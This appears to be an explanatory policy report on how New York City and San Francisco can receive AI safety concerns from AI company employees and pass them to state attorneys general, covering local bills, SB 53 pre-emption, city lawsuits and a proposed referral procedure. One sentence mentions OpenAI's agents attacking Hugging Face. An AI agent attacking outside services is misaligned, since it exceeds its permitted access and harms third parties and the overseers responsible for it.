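Suppose an AI company sells a city hospital a system for sorting emergency patients, and an employee knows that the company hid a failed test to win the contract. She could report this to the Department of Investigation as fraud against the city. The city's whistleblower law may also protect her, because it covers employees of firms with city contracts worth more than $100,000 who report certain kinds of misconduct connected with the contract. If she learned instead that the company's unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, the contract would not give the department authority to investigate that danger.

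The bill requiring contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours would strengthen this channel. An employee who knew that her company had not reported an incident could report a clear violation of the deadline without having to persuade anyone that a risk was unacceptable. Some frontier developers may sell to the city directly, but others may reach it only through a software supplier, and the bill would be much weaker if it applied to the supplier and not to the developer.

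### Should a city try?

Menin, a former commissioner of the consumer department, told Gioino that the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" while AI has very little regulation. She taught a course at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead", on what cities should do when the federal government fails to act. She argues that regulation would increase the public's faith in AI products, which would help the industry.

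The comparison with nail salons works for selling but is weaker for research, because a city inspector can smell the fumes in a salon, while nobody at the city can look at a model and see what it might do. The validation bill would leave that judgement to outside experts, but they would need a standard to apply. Tomkowitz complains that several of the bills depend on standards that do not exist yet. The criticism is fair, and whistleblowers should share it, because employees cannot report violations of a standard that has not been written.

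Williams gives a different reason to act early. In his statement to the Council, he said governments had been left to correct the damage from smartphones and social media, which the companies had often known about. If companies know about harms first, their employees do too, and a city that can hear from those employees need not wait for victims. But his remedy is to limit exposure to AI until companies show that it is safe. A city can do that far more easily in its own schools and offices than in the market as a whole.

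Business groups also worry about a patchwork of rules. Tomkowitz warns that small firms would struggle with different requirements from the city, the state and other governments, and that broad definitions could cover ordinary office software. The concern about differing requirements is stronger for a restaurant with a booking chatbot than for OpenAI, and the Council could address it by exempting small businesses or limiting the validation bill to powerful models. But limiting the bill to powerful models would bring it closer to what the RAISE Act covers and make a pre-emption challenge easier.

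Levine has put more weight on using existing laws. The Chief reported that in a speech the week before the hearing, he set out a strategy of enforcing them and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. This approach is probably more useful to employees in the short term. A deception case needs no new AI standard and is hard to pre-empt, and an insider can supply the evidence it needs of what the company knew when it made its claims.

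### Where the bills stand

The ten bills were still proposals when the Chamber submitted its testimony on 26 October, and the Council does not appear to have passed any of them since. Int. 919 was before the Committee on Consumer and Worker Protection in June 2026. The bill on unconscionable practices and the department's rule on customer service chatbots were pending in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. An employee who reports to the city now should not expect a reward.

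## California cities: what state law forbids them and what their attorneys can still do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, but the city's Board of Supervisors (its council) has less freedom to regulate them than New York City's council does. SB 53, a state law, overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The city attorney can still sue an AI company under older state laws, and an employee's evidence could help in such a case.

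### What SB 53 takes away from cities

The clause, in section 5 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), displaces any local law or rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their "management of catastrophic risk". That date is almost nine months before the governor signed the Act, so the clause also covers rules that a city passed while the Legislature was still debating.

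| What San Francisco might do | Does the clause stop it? |
|---|---|
| Make frontier developers get outside approval for catastrophic risks before training a model | Yes |
| Make frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the city | Yes |
| Ban the local sale of any AI product that has not had independent testing | Uncertain |
| Protect AI contractors who report catastrophic dangers | Probably, if the rule covers only frontier developers |
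| Put safety terms in a city contract | Probably not |
| Restrict where technology companies can open offices | Probably not |
| Tell city staff how they may use AI | No |
| Pass a resolution, hold a hearing or send a report to the attorney general | No |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "specifically". A rule for every business that sells AI, like the lead bill in New York City, does not single out frontier developers. OpenAI could reply that a testing rule is still about catastrophic risk if the tests are for that risk.

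The danger in the water-plant example probably falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, so the city may be free to make a rule about that danger.

Such a rule could still fail for other reasons. In *Sherwin-Williams v. City of Los Angeles* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that a local law is invalid if it duplicates or contradicts state law, or enters a field that the state has fully occupied. The city would argue that the Legislature defined the field it wanted to occupy in SB 53 and left the rest open to local rules. The argument is reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

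A city might also want to protect the contractors and outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out. An ordinance that covered only frontier developers would probably fail, since SB 53 treats whistleblowing as part of the same subject. A city would have a better chance with a rule protecting anyone in any industry who reports a serious danger to a city department, but an employer could still argue that the state's general whistleblower statute already covers the field.

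### What a city can still do without regulating

The clause displaces laws, and a purchase contract is not a law, so San Francisco could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer shared its safety tests. An ordinance that imposed conditions on models the city was not buying would be harder to defend, because a court could treat it as regulation.

San Francisco can also set rules for its own departments. The Board of Supervisors approved an ordinance requiring them to disclose how they use AI, according to Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco’s government is using AI*. The ordinance's sponsor, Hillary Ronen, called its passage "surprisingly easy."

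The supervisors can also pass resolutions and hold hearings. They once voted unanimously to support four state AI bills, a week after a hearing on AI in local elections, as *With Rising AI-Generated Disinformation Circulating Nationally, Supervisor Preston Leads Local Response* recounts. A hearing on safety at AI laboratories would also be lawful, and SB 53 does not stop a supervisor from sending what she hears to the state.

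SB 53 gives cities a small role in emergencies. A developer can send its 24-hour warning of imminent danger to a local public safety agency, which could mean San Francisco's police or fire department. SB 53 would not give the department any power to inspect the model.

Nor can a city collect the Act's penalties, since only the attorney general can sue for them.

### Suing under the Unfair Competition Law

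The state's Unfair Competition Law has many more enforcers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* allows a city attorney to sue in the name of the people of California if the city:

- has more than 750,000 residents
- is a combined city and county, which only San Francisco is
- has a full-time city prosecutor, who must have the district attorney's consent

Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco are large enough to qualify. Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, is far too small, but the county's lawyer can sue there because San Jose is in the same county. Meta is in Menlo Park, whose county has no city that large, so the district attorney would be the more likely local enforcer.

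An employee's complaint can start a case, because the statute lets these officials sue on the complaint of any "person". Unlike private plaintiffs, the officials do not have to show that anyone lost money. That requirement could be an obstacle for the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the three other non-profits that sued five AI companies in San Francisco in November 2026.

The city attorney may also be able to challenge conduct outside the city. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law for violations outside his county, and the same reasoning probably applies to a city attorney.

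If the water-plant engineer's company advertised that its model had passed every safety test, the city attorney could sue for deception, as New York City's consumer department could. If the company said nothing about its tests, the office would have to argue that releasing the model was "unfair", a much vaguer standard.

A city attorney might be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. The attorney might sue a developer for ignoring its published safety framework and ask for a court order and penalties, though the penalties would be smaller than those under SB 53.

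The developer would object that the Legislature let only the attorney general enforce SB 53. The city has a good answer, because SB 53 restricts only who can recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and another clause preserves rights and remedies under existing law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks an unfair competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does not obviously do either, but the question is untested.

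The pre-emption clause should not stop a suit like this, because it overrides laws that cities adopt, and the city would be enforcing state law.

### Suing over a public nuisance

Smaller cities can also use public nuisance law. Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 731*, the city attorney of any town or city where a public nuisance exists can ask a court to end it, regardless of the city's population. The district attorney or county counsel has the same right and can sue even if the city attorney refuses.

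A city attorney must sue if the city's legislature orders it. San Francisco's supervisors cannot pass a law on how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, but they could order a lawsuit claiming that the company's testing endangers the city.

The city would find it hardest to show that the nuisance exists in San Francisco. The engineers may work there while the model runs in a data centre in another state, and the likely victims could be anywhere. The city could argue that its hospitals and internet-connected computers are at risk, but a judge may require more than the possibility of an attack.

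Local governments have won large sums through nuisance cases, although slowly. Ten California cities and counties, including San Francisco, took part in a case against lead paint makers that began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Lead paint was already in people's homes and had poisoned children, whereas an unreleased AI model may not have hurt anyone yet.

The state's suit against OpenAI relies on the same two bodies of law (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A judge's ruling on the nuisance claim would help city attorneys decide whether to bring their own. Until then, a city attorney with limited staff would probably do better to help the state or look at a company the state has not sued.

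### San Francisco's case against deepfake websites

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, used the Unfair Competition Law to sue the owners of 16 popular websites that use AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. He also cited state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography.

One defendant, Briver LLC, settled in 2025, agreeing to pay $100,000 and never again run a website that makes such images without consent. A judge approved the settlement on 30 May, and by early June ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars had helped take them down.

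By February 2026, a second defendant had settled and 11 sites in total had closed. Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant does not respond, against at least three others, and his office was still trying to deliver court papers to one more. These figures come from Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. In July 2026, Chiu turned to companies that distribute similar software, sending Apple and Google legal notices demanding that they remove 13 face-swapping apps from their stores, as reported in ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*.

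The case shows that a city can get results against AI businesses outside its borders, but it is a limited guide to suing a frontier developer. Two of Chiu's lawyers got the idea from a news article, and anyone could see what the websites did, but a developer's internal test logs are not open to outsiders. OpenAI would also be much easier to find than an anonymous website owner, and much better able to pay for years of litigation.

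Chiu's office invited people with information about deepfakes to use its consumer complaint portal or its hotline, (415) 554-3977. An AI company employee with evidence of deception could start there too, although neither channel appears to be designed for whistleblowers.

### San Francisco's whistleblower programme

San Francisco also has an official whistleblower programme, but it is for complaints about the city itself. The Controller, the city's chief financial officer, investigates poor public services, waste, misuse of city money and misconduct by city staff.

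Anyone can report to San Francisco's Whistleblower Program, including anonymously. The Office of the Controller's *Whistleblower Program Frequently Asked Questions* says that the programme investigates a private organisation only if the allegation relates to a city contract or grant held by that organisation. The programme would therefore not normally investigate an OpenAI employee's report about a dangerous internal model, even if the city buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff.

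The programme could cover the water-plant engineer's report if San Francisco had bought her company's model to help run its own water system and the company had hidden the failed test to win the contract. Her report would then concern a city contract, and the Controller could investigate whether the city got what it paid for. He still could not investigate what the same model might do to another city's water.

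The programme does have a written referral practice. It directs reports of lawbreaking outside the Controller's jurisdiction to "the appropriate agency", and it must send possible crimes to the district attorney or another law enforcement agency. How this works for an AI employee depends on what she reports:

1. If she reports that a large frontier developer ignored its own safety framework, she is alleging a breach of SB 53. The programme should direct the report elsewhere, and the state attorney general is the obvious recipient.
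2. If she reports a dangerous model but no violation, the practice does not clearly apply. Staff could close the report without sending it to anyone.

The published guidance sets no deadline for referrals and does not mention AI or the attorney general's hotline. Much of it covers referrals to other city offices, so the person who opens a report might not know that SB 53 exists.

Confidentiality is also limited. The city can release information when it refers a matter to another agency, and disclose a person's identity if an investigation requires it. The programme strongly advises people who fear retaliation to leave out identifying details. It also warns that it may be unable to judge an anonymous report without an interview, so an engineer who stays anonymous for her safety may not get a proper investigation.

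An AI company employee who files a report with San Francisco's whistleblower programme cannot withdraw it, and the programme generally will not tell her what happened to it. The city's own ban on retaliation covers only city officers and employees, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Whistleblower Program Statutes*, so she would have to rely on state law for protection.

The programme's form asks for an employee's department and the estimated cost to the city, which suits complaints about city staff, such as a clerk who fakes expense claims. An AI company employee can usually report more quickly and safely by calling the attorney general directly.

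### The campaign at City Hall

In September 2026 campaigners asked San Francisco's City Hall to treat AI as a public safety threat. The city does not appear to have published a formal answer.

SB 53 would not stop the city from calling AI a threat. The supervisors could hold hearings with former laboratory staff, and emergency planners could prepare for an AI-driven attack on a hospital. The city could also name an official to receive concerns from AI employees and train the whistleblower programme's staff to recognise such concerns. But calling AI a threat would not give the city any new power over developers. If the campaigners want the city to limit what frontier developers train, they will need the Legislature to change SB 53.

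In early December the supervisors advanced a measure that would make it harder for technology companies to use some light industrial buildings. The local news site Mission Local emphasized the effect on AI companies, headlining its report *S.F. supervisors move to regulate AI labs* (Waldron, 2026). The pre-emption clause probably does not apply, because the measure regulates who can use buildings rather than catastrophic risk. The measure would not make the models safer, though it might make a company more willing to listen to the supervisors.

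### One statewide rule or local power

The clause on local rules received little public debate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, but gives no reason for it. The last amendments appeared only days before the committee's September 2025 hearing, and the committee acknowledged that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions.

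A single rule makes sense for several reasons. A company trains one model for customers everywhere and cannot follow one training rule in San Francisco and another in Oakland. California has more than 480 cities, and very few could hire people who understand a frontier model's safety tests. A company might also avoid a strict local rule by moving its research staff a few miles, and a city that feared losing those jobs might weaken the rule.

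The case for local power is that the state can leave gaps in its law and bar local governments from filling them. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and San Francisco cannot adopt its own reporting rule for catastrophic risk to cover such incidents. The city's ambulances and hospitals would still have to respond if a model caused a disaster there.

Chiu's deepfake case also supports a local role. He told Mantzarlis that his office was surprised nobody had taken action against the websites before. However, he was mostly enforcing laws written by the state and Congress, so the case is better evidence for letting cities enforce rules than for letting them write their own.

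The Legislature could keep one rule and still let the attorneys of large cities sue for SB 53's penalties, as they can under the Unfair Competition Law, perhaps after giving the attorney general the first chance. Developers would worry about conflicting lawsuits, but an employee could turn to a city attorney if the attorney general did nothing. The Legislature would also need to add city attorneys to the officials whom covered employees can safely tell about a catastrophic danger. Otherwise, an employee could lose her job for warning the city about a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

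## How a city can pass a safety concern to the state

No city appears to have published an agreement with its state attorney general on reports from AI company employees. Some states and cities have written arrangements for consumer complaints and police misconduct, and a council office that hears from an AI engineer could use these as a model. The office would need to be careful, because an engineer can lose her legal protection by reporting to the wrong office or reporting too early.

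### Existing arrangements

Massachusetts has an unusually detailed system. Its attorney general pays local offices to handle consumer complaints, under rules set out in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Local Consumer Program Grant Standards and Responsibilities Handbook* (2024). The handbook covers the year to June 2025, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *2025 Call for Grant Applications* (2025) offered grants for a further year. A complaint moves through the system like this:

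1. A consumer complains to the local office, or complains to the attorney general, who assigns the case to a local office.
2. Local staff try to reach the consumer within five business days. They must not contact the business before they have communicated with her.
3. Staff upload their notes and letters to the attorney general's complaint database as they work, so the state can read the file without waiting for a referral.
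4. If another agency is better placed to help, the local office can refer the complaint there. It must tell the consumer about the referral and the reasons for it, both verbally and in writing.
5. If anyone makes a written request for the records, the local office must forward it to the attorney general the same business day. The attorney general's staff decide what to release.

An AI engineer would benefit from most of this, especially the rule against contacting the business first. But the programme would turn her away, because it takes only complaints from individuals seeking a remedy for a purchase, such as a refund. Filing a complaint would also be unsafe for her, since staff may give the business a copy if it asks. When a local office refers a signed complaint elsewhere without working on it, staff record the result as "Referral – Resolution Unknown", so the office may never learn what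 happened.

New York makes some referrals compulsory. When a local police force receives at least five complaints about one officer within two years, from five or more people and about five separate incidents, its head must send them to a unit in the attorney general's office. The unit must then investigate, according to the New York State Senate's *Law enforcement misconduct investigative office*. The duty to investigate would be well worth copying for AI, but without the five-complaint threshold, because an AI laboratory may only ever produce one complaint.

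New York City also requires referrals, but to another city office. A council member who hears about corruption, gross mismanagement or similar misconduct from a city employee must normally pass the report to the Department of Investigation. The same applies to reports from employees of companies with city contracts worth more than $100,000, if the misconduct concerns the contract. These rules are in the *Protection of sources of information* section of the city's administrative code. The department logged 1,968 complaints from city employees in the 2023 financial year, including those made to it directly.

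Two measures from 2026 come closer to what an AI referral would need, though neither deals with AI laboratories. In January, the mayor ordered the city's consumer department to coordinate with the state attorney general on deceptive subscriptions (Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*). In August, the department and the Manhattan district attorney agreed to share confidential information and coordinate their cases on wage theft, tenant harassment and fraud against immigrants (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani, D.A. Bragg and DCWP Commissioner Levine Join Forces* (2026)). But the district attorney is a local prosecutor and cannot enforce the RAISE Act.

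### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

To handle these reports well, a city needs to know what makes people report and what puts them off. Beri and Baker, whose figures on retaliation appear earlier, also studied motives, using a random sample of 30 cases since 1970 from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, mostly reading interviews and press reports, and recorded up to 58 details.

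| What the study counted | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Hoped for money | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Feared a loss of social standing | 47–77% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
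| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The figures are ranges because some cases had missing information. The lower figure is correct if none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the higher figure is correct if all of them did. The ranges do not measure how far the sample might differ from whistleblowers in general.

Only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them, so the figure for money is weak evidence of how well rewards work. Beri and Baker base their support for rewards mainly on economic research, experiments and the SEC's record. The only person in their sample who may have acted purely for money is Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud.

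The figure for anonymity is even less reliable. Four people sought it and all got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. People who stay anonymous seldom become famous, so a list of famous whistleblowers will miss most of them. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, four out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4 to 31 per cent.

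Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a specialised AI whistleblower office:

- rewards similar to the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, or higher, and penalties large enough that breaking the law does not pay
- a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence
- anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, with strong cybersecurity
- enough staff and money to process the tips
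- publicity, public endorsements to build trust, and an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have something to report

The recommendation on staff reflects the SEC's experience. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. A council member's office would receive far fewer reports about AI, but it probably has nobody whose job is to read them.

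The study cannot show what makes a whistleblower succeed, because every case in it succeeded. Even if 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had moral motives, colleagues who kept quiet may have had them too. Beri and Baker looked for information about such colleagues but found too little to publish as separate data. All the cases also predate ChatGPT, and 43 per cent involved government bodies.

The study is about how to attract tips, so it does not test ways of passing a report between offices. Its findings do suggest that a city office should avoid taking a report and then going silent, because many of the people it covers doubted that anyone would act, and silence will confirm that doubt. Beri and Baker also had the impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to make good decisions, which is a reason to give them short written instructions.

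### A proposed referral procedure

The procedure below is a proposal that no city appears to have adopted. It is for a council member's aide with no training in AI or employment law who gets an unexpected call from an engineer.

1. **Warn her before she gives details.** The aide should say that he may be unable to keep the conversation secret, that he cannot give legal advice, and that the law may protect her only if she tells someone else first. Springfield, Massachusetts, does part of this already. The letter at the front of the Springfield Mayor's Office of Consumer Information's *Complaint Form* tells people that its staff are not lawyers and that the attorney general can see the information they gather. The main hazard is that the engineer explains everything in her first sentence, so the office should also put the warning on its website and voicemail.

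2. **Collect the minimum.** The aide needs to know which state she works in, whether she is reporting a broken law or a danger, whether she has told a supervisor, and how to reach her safely. He does not need her name, the name of the model or any documents.

A city may have to release an employee's report under California's public-records law, which covers local agencies as well as the state, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021). In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017), the state's Supreme Court applied the law to messages about public business on officials' personal phones. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure only if they make them under its whistleblower section, which does not list cities as recipients. The city might find another exemption, but a city aide cannot promise the employee that it will.

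Trade secret law is another reason not to give a test log to an aide who has just said he may be unable to keep a secret. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires the engineer to speak in confidence.

3. **Check for immediate danger.** The aide should ask whether anyone could be hurt within hours or days. If so, he should call the emergency services, and his opening warning should make clear that he will do this even without her consent. He probably can't judge a technical claim, so he should call if in doubt.

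4. **Identify the competent office.** A frontier developer's broken safety promise is a matter for the state attorney general. A lie to customers could also go to the city's consumer lawyers, and fraud in a city contract to its inspector general. If the aide guesses wrong, the report may pass through several offices, and more people will learn about it each time. Massachusetts gives local offices a week to return a complaint that the attorney general sent them by mistake. An AI agreement could set a similar limit, or a shorter one.

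5. **Obtain consent.** The engineer can contact the state herself, let the aide pass on the report without her name, or let him include it. Massachusetts gets a consumer's permission through her signature on the complaint form, but a signature would put a whistleblower's name in the city's files. The aide can note her choice without identifying her. In New York City he also has to warn her that a council member must refer some reports about city contractors to the Department of Investigation, whether or not she agrees.

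6. **Transfer the report securely.** The aide should use the state's whistleblower channel, not email a contact in the attorney general's office. California's confidentiality rule covers information that arrives through its hotline. New York's portal gives a code to whoever files the complaint, so if the aide files it, investigators can put questions only to him. It is better for the engineer to file it and keep the code.

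7. **Confirm receipt.** The aide should ask the state for a reference number or the name of the person responsible, and tell the engineer within seven days. This is the European deadline that Ganz and Koch hold up as a model for agencies. New York City already gives its own employees something similar when they complain of retaliation: a written acknowledgement within 15 days and a named contact. A message to the engineer's work phone or email could expose her, so the aide should use only the contact method she chose.

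8. **Close the loop.** After three months the aide should ask the state what happened and tell the engineer. The answer may only be that the report arrived, because attorneys general often keep investigations confidential. He should prepare her for this at the start, or she may assume that the state ignored her.

Under this procedure, the city does not investigate the concern, because an aide who called the company to check the story could expose the engineer before the state had seen her report.

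### The same report in two cities

The advice a council member's aide gives an AI company employee depends heavily on where the aide works, as an invented case shows. An engineer builds the phone app for a large frontier developer. In its published safety framework, the company promises that before releasing a model, it will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer sees in a planning document that a vice-president cancelled the test to meet the launch date. The company released the model last week. She is not on the safety team and has told nobody at work, but she mentions the cancelled test to an aide she knows.

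A skipped test does not show that the model is dangerous, because the model might have passed easily. The engineer is therefore much better placed to report a broken promise than a danger, and the promise matters only if a law requires the company to keep it.

**San Francisco.** The broken promise violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 should protect the engineer if she reports it to a government agency, and a conversation with a supervisor's aide probably counts. She does not have to tell her manager first. Section 1102.5 allows companies to punish employees for revealing trade secrets, and the company might argue that this is why it punished her, so she should not show the aide the planning document.

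If the framework never promised the test, there may be no violation, in which case neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 would protect the engineer, whoever she told. A colleague on the safety team might have protection if she reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but not if she told the aide.

The aide cannot tell which of these situations he is in without hearing the details. He should stop her, give her the attorney general's hotline number, and suggest that she speak to a lawyer before she calls.

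The attorney general can seek a penalty for the skipped test if the framework required it. The city attorney might be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though no court appears to have ruled on that use of SB 53. The supervisors could hold a hearing, but if they asked about one cancelled test, the company would quickly realize that someone had reported it. If the framework did not require the test, the attorney general may not be able to do much because, as LawAI points out, he has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

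In New York City, Section 740 clearly covers the engineer's report to the aide if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific, even if the company has broken no law. She may struggle to show this from a skipped test alone, but it would help if the company's previous model had nearly failed the same test.

Her bigger problem is that section 740 normally requires her to tell a supervisor first, and she has told nobody at work. She could rely on the exception for a supervisor who already knows about the problem and will not correct it, because the vice-president cancelled the test and the company released the model anyway. The company could reply that nobody had asked the vice-president to reconsider.

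If she has already told the aide, she could email her manager, allow a reasonable time for a response, and then report to the attorney general. This would probably protect her report to the attorney general, but the company could claim that it fired her for telling the aide. The email would also identify her as the likely source before the state had heard anything. A lawyer may be able to help her decide whether an exception is strong enough to let her stay silent at work. The aide should ask whether she has told a supervisor before asking anything else about the problem.

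The RAISE Act does not require the company to follow its framework until 1 January 2027. The attorney general could act before then if the company had told customers that it tests every model, and the city's consumer department could too if those customers were consumers.

If the company had also sold the model to the city for more than $100,000 and hidden the skipped test to win the contract, the council member would probably have to refer the report to the Department of Investigation. The engineer would then have a separate right under the city's code to sue over retaliation and recover double back pay. The code does not require her to tell her employer first.

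| | San Francisco | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Does telling the aide count as telling the government? | Probably | Yes |
| Must she tell a supervisor first? | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Is she protected if the framework required the test? | Probably | From January, if she meets the rule on telling a supervisor |
| Is she protected if it did not? | No | Only if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger, and meets the same rule |
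| Who can seek a penalty for the skipped test? | The attorney general, and perhaps the city attorney | The attorney general, under the RAISE Act from January |
| What should the aide give her? | The hotline number | The address of the state's whistleblower portal |

### Signposting or forwarding

In both cities the aide can signpost, which means telling the engineer how to reach the attorney general, or forward the report himself.

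Signposting is usually safer for the employee than having an aide forward her report. SB 53 protects a covered employee for "disclosing" information to the attorney general, and a company could argue that an employee who spoke only to an aide had not done that. The problem is smaller in New York, where disclosures to the aide are already protected. Signposting also leaves less in the city's files and gives investigators a first-hand account. An aide who forwards a report may get it wrong, for example by writing that the model failed a test when the company never ran one.

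The disadvantage is that some people will take the attorney general's number and never call. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample doubted that anyone would act, even though they all eventually reported. If the city forwards the concern itself, the state gets the information even if the engineer loses her nerve. The attorney general's staff may also answer a council member's office faster than they would an anonymous caller.

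The aide can avoid much of this trade-off by calling the attorney general's office and asking who handles reports from employees of AI companies, without mentioning the engineer's company or the problem. He can then give the engineer that person's name and check a week later that she got through. He should forward the report only if she asks him to, if the law requires it, or if someone is in immediate danger.

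A city could make referrals easier by agreeing on the details with the attorney general in advance. The agreement would name a contact for AI reports, set deadlines for acknowledging them and returning misdirected ones, and specify who answers public-records requests. A city may not need a new law for this, since New York City's agreement with the Manhattan district attorney is a memorandum of understanding. SB 53's pre-emption clause should not prevent San Francisco from signing such an agreement, because the agreement would not regulate developers. But it could not add the city to the list of people whom covered employees can safely tell about a danger, so San Francisco's aides would still have to start by warning employees of this.
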